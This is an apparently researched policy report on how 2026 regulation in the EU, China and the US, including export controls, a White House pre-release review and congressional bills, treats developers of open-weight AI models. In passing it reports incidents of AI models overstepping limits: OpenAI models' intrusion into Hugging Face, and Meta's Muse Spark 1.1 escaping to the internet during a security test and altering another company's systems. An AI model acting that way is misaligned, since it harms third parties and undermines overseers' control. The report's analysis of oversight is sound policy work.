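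The university's position is less certain if it publishes the model. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, but under the Act, supplying a model counts only if it is part of "a commercial activity", whether or not the model is free. A university that posts weights for other scientists has a good argument that its activity is not commercial. The argument is weaker if companies help fund the model or the university promotes it to businesses.

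People who modify a published model become its provider only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The threshold is relative, so the cost of reaching it depends on the model they start from. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used above to cost a training run, a third of the original compute would cost roughly:

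| Original model | A third of its compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any model just above 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4 × 10^23 | $550,000 |
| Apertus 70B | 2.1 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | $18 million |

A well-funded university group could reach the threshold by retraining a small model, but hardly any could by retraining Llama 3.1 405B. SB 1047's $10 million minimum would have protected small groups better. The EU compensates by requiring most modifiers to document only their own changes. Someone who retrained a systemic-risk model heavily enough to reach the threshold would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

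### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models on the market before that date, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

*EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Real Enforcement* (Gao, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and require a provider to withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and notes that a company can be fined just for refusing to hand over information. The higher figure applies, so a small developer could be fined up to €15 million, more than the estimated $9 million computing cost of Apertus's main training run, though a regulator would rarely impose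 the maximum.

These powers are strong, but they do not amount to licensing. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may publish the model without waiting for an answer. Stan's article describes a power to evaluate models before release, but the Act doesn't make release depend on the evaluation. The main sanction comes after publication, and an order to withdraw an open model would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

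The Commission's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post. So far the Act has mainly meant paperwork for open developers, but a larger and more active AI Office might interpret "reduce systemic risks" in ways that are harder for them to satisfy.

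### Services and weights in China

China's rules are much closer to licensing, though they mainly cover services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) ranked the draft among China's three most concrete and influential rules on algorithms and AI. Under the final text, if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering it to the public in mainland China. Regulators apply this description to most public chatbots.

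China's cybersecurity standards committee set out tests for models in February 2024. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers, and at least 500 more that the model should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of those 500 or more questions. It also had to answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so the company could not pass by making it refuse everything. The tests mostly concerned political content, discrimination and other unlawful or unreliable answers, and covered little on biological weapons or hacking.

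China's requirement is officially a filing, but it works like a licence to run a service because regulators test the model themselves and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing. Regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not limited the market to a handful of companies.

On the most natural reading of the Interim Measures, publishing weights does not trigger the assessment. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those sold through an API. They never mention weights, and a developer who only uploads files for others to run is not operating a service. Open developers still have reasons to file. Most run their own chatbots, and under the 2024 standard, companies that built services on someone else's model were to choose one that regulators had already accepted. An unfiled open model was therefore of little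 use to a Chinese business serving the public.

The filing process also does not control what people abroad do with published weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on which the original followed the Chinese government's line. DeepSeek's own service in China was unaffected. If Chinese regulators had made developers responsible for every derivative, no company could have published a model that could be retrained this way.

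The Interim Measures expressly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Researchers must still follow ethics rules, including measures for the ethical review of AI research that ten government agencies issued in April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the measures as part of a system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own projects. Such reviews can delay a study, but they are closer to a university ethics review than to a government permit.

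China may still adopt a broader law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft of a general AI law has appeared.

### The export controls of October 2026

In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Sinica Podcast said the talks could change how Chinese developers release weights, and that officials were trying to balance the models' competitiveness against security risks.

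On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of some and require a licence for others. For example, according to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), it would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

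The effect on a Chinese developer would depend on how it supplies the model to people abroad:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own cloud |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
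| Shares technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
| Exports prohibited technology | Forbidden |

The ministry says automatic licensing allows a company to export practically as soon as it files. By the definitions used earlier, the open-source route would formally be a licence but would work as registration. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that any licensing law must end open release. However, officials could stop issuing licences automatically, and the ministry says it will adjust the list as technology develops.

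The prohibited list is a more serious risk for open developers, because the automatic licence presumably cannot authorise an export that the government forbids outright. A general-purpose model that writes good code can also write malicious code, so a developer would need to know whether its weights contain the prohibited technology or merely have an ability that someone could misuse. The ministry says it has set specific technical limits for most items. If officials defined the malicious-code limit broadly, they could bar the open release of China's most capable coding models without mentioning open source.

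A temporary registration requirement began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and they decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. The form requires details of the recipient and the destination country. A developer can supply these for an ordinary sale but not for a public file, because it doesn't know who will download it.

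DeepSeek and MiniMax had nonetheless registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with state television. Yicai's *MiniMax Completes Export Registration* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange its registration covered both open-source release and overseas licensing, for several recent models and some it had yet to release. A company can evidently register a model in advance and publish it later without waiting again.

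AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) overstates the registrations by calling them state approval, since the notice gives officials no express power to refuse one. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China had already been using DeepSeek's models. The founder of a Chinese start-up told Cailian Press, in *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration* (2026), that smaller companies had had to guess at the rules and so had been cautious abroad. A clear procedure might make release easier for them. But the two companies known to have registered quickly are among China's best-known developers, and the ministry had consulted major companies while preparing the list, so their speed is weak evidence of how it would treat an unknown university laboratory.

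### Releases under both systems

European developers continued to publish models after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025. Swiss institutions released Apertus the following month, having designed its data collection and documentation to satisfy the Act. They published the training data sources and left out websites whose owners had opted out. Apertus shows that a university project can comply with the Act's lighter tier of duties, though its public funding and purpose made openness about data easier than it would be for a company. It used about 63 per cent of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so a successor trained with about 60 per cent more compute would face much heavier duties.

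Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 41 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND estimate its training would have passed 10^25 FLOP only if Mistral used more than about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral did not disclose the number at release. Earlier that year, however, it had kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 private, possibly for the ordinary commercial reason of selling access to its better models.

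Chinese developers published far more open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and V4 Pro in 2026. Alibaba published the Qwen3 family in April 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service that September. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the ministry was discussing restrictions. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after registration had begun.

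These releases provide little evidence about whether open models could survive a licensing requirement for publishing weights, because China's filing system did not impose one. They do undermine the broader claim that strict government control of AI services drives developers away from open release. Chinese developers also had strong reasons to publish that were unrelated to the filing rules. The government encourages open-source AI, and American chip controls limit how many foreign customers Chinese companies can serve from their own machines. Published weights let those customers run the models on their own hardware, which also reassures businesses that would not send data to China. When Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's service in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, Italians could still download the weights.

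Some developers withheld open-weight models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) there because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licences for Llama 3.2's image-reading models and for all of Llama 4 denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, also excluded the EU and contained no explanation.

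Critics of regulation can fairly count these as losses for European researchers, who could find the files online but had no right to use them. But the AI Act is probably not the main reason for Meta's decision. A month before announcing it, Meta had paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It also kept offering Llama 3.2's text-only models in the EU, although the AI Act would apply to them too. The systemic-risk tier cannot easily explain the restrictions on Llama 4 either. Its Scout model has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Hunyuan-Large used about half as much compute as Scout.

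The Commission's guidelines may nevertheless encourage such exclusions. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if a developer outside the EU clearly rules out European use and another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes the model's provider. The original developer can avoid even light obligations with one sentence in a licence, and a small European business might have to document a model it did not train. A licensing law with heavier obligations would need to anticipate the same response from foreign developers.

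## The US pre-release review of 2026 and its exemption for open models

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's duties or China's filing system, but in 2026 the White House began examining some frontier models before their release. Officials called the review voluntary, but critics said it amounted to licensing. It delayed the leading closed developers and exempted open-weight models, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the foreclosure claim were true.

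### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the government. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. The definition did not depend on training compute, revenue or biological weapons risk. The order did not distinguish open models from closed ones.

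A participating developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before those partners get the model, so the order does not limit how long the public might wait.

The order also states that this part does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. "Publishing" and "distributing" are broad enough to include posting weights for download. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that part. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

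### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a confidential letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

The legal basis for the letter was weak. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. American export rules cover the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code, but have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the directive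 on 23 June, argued that this use is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that access to the weights themselves would probably count as a release. The department's theory therefore fits downloadable weights better than the closed service it was used against, although the rules have an exception for software that is already widely available.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. CNBC then reported that the government was dictating which organisations would get early access to new models, a choice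 Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, reproduced as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone. In its view, OpenAI agreed to the limited launch knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. This inference is reasonable, though OpenAI's announcement mentions only its continuing work with the government. An analyst at Georgetown University reached a similar conclusion about the framework that followed. *White House Summons AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026) reports that she described it as a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials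 decide that its model threatens national security.

The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence in the strict sense, for two models and for foreign users. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI broke no law by launching it and could legally have refused the request. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what the leading closed developers faced that summer, provided it is not taken to mean a formal licensing system. They had no application to file, no published standard to meet and no appeal if officials were slow.

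### The unpublished framework

The ban on Fable had ended by early August, when officials presented the finished framework to more than ten companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the companies most likely to be affected were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

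The White House did not publish the text, so outsiders know only what people at the meetings have told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

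Ramkumar described an exemption for American open models. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that the White House had told companies Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. Whether Chinese models are exempt hardly matters in practice, because the government cannot expect Chinese companies to volunteer for review. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

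The reported definition does not make clear whether a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot offered as a service before publishing the weights, counts as closed until the weights are published. If so, an American developer that released a model this way could face a review it would have avoided by publishing the weights on the first day.

### How open models came to be exempt

Lambert quotes a report of a meeting on 9 June at which a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company that had not yet released a model, asked for capability-based exemptions for open models. The request seems to have been for exempting only the weaker models, since Chinese open models were well ahead of the others. The exemption that emerged in August was broader and, as reported, had no upper limit on capability.

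In between, the government came close to restricting open models from China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had considered this before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain security powers. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped all of these plans because they worried about stifling innovation.

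Some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out and approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries then debated options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

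On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Its more than 250 signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and the nonprofit EleutherAI, but no university. OpenAI and Google initially abstained but later signed. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that prohibition is not the right response. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing.

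By then, the administration had begun to treat openness and Chinese behaviour as separate questions. That week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert, large-scale distillation, but called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept sanctions and the Entity List "on the table" for companies that committed theft. The broader restrictions did not go ahead, and The Decoder reports that officials turned to making American models more competitive.

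Companies' lobbying probably helped produce the August exemption, though the evidence is circumstantial. The July letter does not mention the testing framework or include a request for an exemption from it. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in meetings on the framework, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before it was presented. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues in Tech Policy Press that the industry campaign was meant to stop restrictions on Chinese models and "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

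### Amodei's common test and Lambert's charge

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

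Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He agreed with the letter that open weights help competition, but not that broad access necessarily favours defenders, least of all in biology. He wants testing to establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, rather than have either question "decided in advance".

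This position is more favourable to open developers than critics sometimes acknowledge, because it does not require continuing control over users or a presumption against publication. However, the statement does not specify what happens to a model that fails the test. If the government can stop its release, the test works as a licence. Gao reports that Anthropic supports giving the government power to block high-risk models, and the company has drafted a bill. A common test would also be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to discount safeguards that people can remove.

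Two weeks earlier, Lambert had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, mainly over its campaign against distillation rather than its support for testing. He argued that Anthropic would gain a great deal of economic security if the government banned the Chinese developers it accuses, and that it had published little technical evidence against them. He also argued that a company whose models are as powerful as Anthropic claims should be able to secure its own service. In his view, the campaign amounted to asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, because businesses that build on those models depend on their continued improvement.

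Amodei's statement partly answers this, since he rejects a blanket ban and asks only for action against "industrial-scale" distillation. But if the government put Moonshot on the Entity List for distillation, American users could lose access to its open models just as they would under a ban. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Decoder adds that Anthropic declined to comment and that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. These reports support the claim that closed companies wanted tougher treatment of Chinese competitors, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted to outlaw open weights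 in general.

Lambert's forecast has held up less well than his criticism. In July he predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, probably within six months. Less than a month later the White House exempted open models, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lambert had also written that open models had no central economic champion and that closed companies lobbied far more effectively. Within two weeks Nvidia began advocating for open models, and Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed the letter.

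### The case for the exemption and the case against it

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A closed developer controls one model and the place where it runs, so testers can examine what customers will use. People modify an open model as soon as it is published, so Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still leave users with "a misleading government-approved glow". He also expects mandatory testing to turn into licensing, and its costs to fall hardest on small developers and research groups. He would rather have open developers publish repeatable evaluations, and have the government test high-risk systems as they run, with their tools, permissions and network access.

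His first point is correct about safeguards but weaker about abilities, because a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss remains useful after someone removes the model's refusals. Testing systems as they run is sensible for a hospital or a power company, but it does nothing about a criminal who runs a downloaded model privately and has no reason to submit it for inspection. The concern about cost applies mainly to a mandatory scheme with a low threshold.

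MacCarthy argues for covering open models with an example from Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in sparing the new version the testing that the old one needed merely because Meta intended to give it away. (Meta might have escaped review in either case, if Ramkumar's sources were right about which companies the framework would affect.)

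He would go further than testing and ban models that fail, including open ones. He would apply the ban to hosting platforms and cloud companies, and seek China's cooperation on models beyond American reach. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests.

The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds alone for the most capable models. Anthropic could switch Fable off in June, but nobody can recall published weights. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, yet the framework covers only closed models. The better arguments for the exemption are about competition and trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Open developers also have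 good reason to fear a secret standard that officials can change at will, even if they would accept the same test under published rules.

### Whether the exemption lasted

Officials presented the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August meeting, they told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to extend it to powerful open-weight models (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

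No public report up to early December shows that the change took effect. The framework was still secret in September, when *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted it published. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The exemption therefore probably still stands, but nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can check, and officials could amend the unpublished framework without telling the developers it affects.

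### A weak test of the foreclosure claim

The events of 2026 are evidence against the prediction that a government with a say over model releases will use it to favour closed companies. The administration switched off Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's, while open developers kept publishing. Meta released a new open-weight model within days of the August briefings, according to the blog SmarterX. Companies with an interest in open weights also proved to be powerful lobbyists, which is missing from accounts of small open developers facing a few giants. Universities benefited, though they were not consulted much, because the exemption did not restrict the supply of weights that most of their research on large models needs.

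But open developers owe this outcome to a political decision and not to any legal protection. The same administration had been discussing sanctions and cloud bans a few weeks earlier. The measures it used on closed models also differ greatly in how they would affect an open one:

| Measure | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days' access for government testers | Can comply | Can comply before publishing |
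| Secure storage and access logs during review | Can comply | Can comply until it publishes |
| Early access for selected partners | OpenAI complied with GPT-5.6 | Can comply, if partners do not leak the weights |
| No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Anthropic complied by switching its models off | Can comply only by not publishing |

The first three would mean delay and some expense. The fourth would end open release of any model it covered, although it contains no rule about openness. It is also the measure that made the voluntary review hard to refuse. If the Commerce Department sent the same kind of letter to an American company about to publish weights, the company would have to keep them private or challenge the order in court. Critics of licensing can fairly point out that the government could do this under an existing export power, without a new licensing law.

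The 2026 review was voluntary and exempted open models, so it cannot show whether they would survive a mandatory scheme that included them. No open developer had to prove that its model was safe, wait for a decision or appeal against a refusal. The government also gave up little by granting the exemption, because the most capable open models were Chinese and would not have entered a voluntary American review anyway. The choice will be harder when an American company wants to publish an open model as capable as the closed ones under review. Officials would then have to allow its release without a test, ask for a test that they have no formal power to enforce, or use the export rules.

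## How bills of 2026 treat developers of open models

While the White House exempted open models from its review, members of Congress were drafting laws that could cover them. They produced at least nine bills and drafts on advanced AI in 2026, and Anthropic circulated another. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act clearly requires government approval before a model is released. Most of the others rely on disclosure, audits or a power to stop dangerous models. Open developers could comply with several of these more easily than with the licence conditions proposed between 2023 and 2025.

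| Bill or draft | Type | Permission needed before release? | Who could block a release? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (March) | Disclosure | No | Nobody | Introduced in the House |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Disclosure and audits | No | Nobody expressly | Discussion draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Disclosure, registration and audits | No | Commerce secretary, for limited periods | Introduced in the House; since revised |
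| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Shutdown power | None reported | Federal government | Unveiled in the House |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Duty of care | None reported | Federal government | Under negotiation when last reported |
| Senate disclosure measure (September) | Disclosure | None reported | None reported | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Prohibition | Covered systems would be illegal | Nobody needs to; the ban applies by itself | Introduced |
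| Anthropic's draft (October) | Audits | No | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Circulated to lawmakers; under revision |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Licensing | Yes | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Government testing and binding standards | In effect, perhaps | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |

The disclosure bills are the mildest. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for developers to reveal how they build, train and deploy foundation models. Developers like Ai2, which already publish their training data, would find this easy, while companies that publish weights but keep their data secret would have more to change. The Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce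 disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026).

### From the Great American draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. Many observers expected the draft to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced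 AI*, 2026).

Between June and July, the drafters made several changes that matter to open developers. The table compares two U.S. House of Representatives bills, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Question | Great American draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Same |
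| Which developers? | Those with revenue over $50 million a year | All that train such a model |
| Who has heavier duties? | Those with revenue over $500 million a year | Those with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years |
| Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an incident if a model's safeguards fail? | Yes | Not by itself |
| Does a fine-tuner become a frontier developer? | Unclear | Probably not, unless it uses over 10^26 operations itself |
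| Are universities exempt? | Only if their revenue is low enough | No, but nearly all would stay in the lightest tier |

Both texts treat "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and later published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would therefore probably have to report on the same model twice. But under the FRONTIER Act it could post the second report when it published the weights. Nobody has to approve the report, so the duty adds some work for the developer but doesn't delay the release.

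A more serious problem in the June draft was its definition of a critical safety incident, which included "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" even if, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, no actual harm occurred. Since people can remove an open model's refusals soon after release, its developer could have faced one incident after another. The July text drops this wording but still lists "loss of control" without defining it. A hostile regulator could argue that a developer loses control of every model it publishes, though that reading is strained because the bill expressly allows for the release of weights.

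Another listed incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights. A permissive open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so ordinary fine-tuning would not count. This is less clear when a licence forbids some uses. If a company learned that someone had retrained its model for a forbidden purpose, it might have to report this to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even though it had published the weights itself.

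The July text also avoids the security problem in the 2024 Romney bill. A large developer must explain in its safety plan how it protects "nonpublic model weights", so this duty ends when the developer publishes the weights.

### Who pays under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* explains that each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

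| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

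The state laws' revenue test could put a big research university in the same tier as Google. The spending test in the July text would correct this by keeping a university with billions in revenue in the lightest tier unless it also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. At the rental prices used above, a university could train about seven models of 10^26 operations before reaching that figure. Ai2's national open-model project spends about $90 million in three years, less than a tenth of the threshold. Donated time on a public supercomputer would probably not count toward the total, since the bill counts amounts "paid or incurred".

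A university in the lightest tier would still face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, the same maximum Google would face for breaking the reporting rules. It would have been safer under an express research exemption like New York's. But sharing a frontier model with colleagues would not count as "deploying" it if the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model, which would cover much academic collaboration.

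The bill would also require officials to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a regulator could not gradually extend the law to universities. The regulator also could not respond by itself if smaller models became very dangerous.

Few open developers would reach the top tier, though Meta almost certainly would. At this level, the Commerce Department licenses the independent verification organisations that assess models, rather than the models themselves. These organisations examine whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the five earlier federal proposals gave developers of open models such a clear opportunity to cite their models' benefits. Meta could argue that defenders would use its weights and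 researchers could study them, and the assessor would have to consider this.

The assessor's incentives are less favourable to open models. It can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. Since a developer cannot correct weights that people have already downloaded, a cautious assessor would want much stronger evidence before an open release than before a closed one. The assessor cannot veto a release, but it must refer a model to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

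OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The July text places the most expensive duties on companies of OpenAI's size and larger, so the endorsement gives little support to critics who suspect large companies of using regulation against smaller rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they may need auditors soon regardless of the bill.

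### Fine-tuned copies

The June draft covered anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, which might include a company that fine-tuned one. The July text adds that a frontier developer must have used more compute than the threshold to train the model. Like the similar wording in the state laws, this probably excludes a business that adapts an open model for customer service.

The definition of a frontier model weakens this protection somewhat, because it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could argue that the first developer's total counts toward the fine-tuner's. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on which changes count as substantial modifications, and those rules could help settle this.

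The bill does not make the original developer automatically liable for what other people do with modified copies of its model. It has no section on compensation for victims, and its penalties apply to breaches of the duties it imposes. However, it defines catastrophic risk to include the risk that deploying a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. When assessing that risk, a large developer planning to publish weights would have to consider how other people might retrain them.

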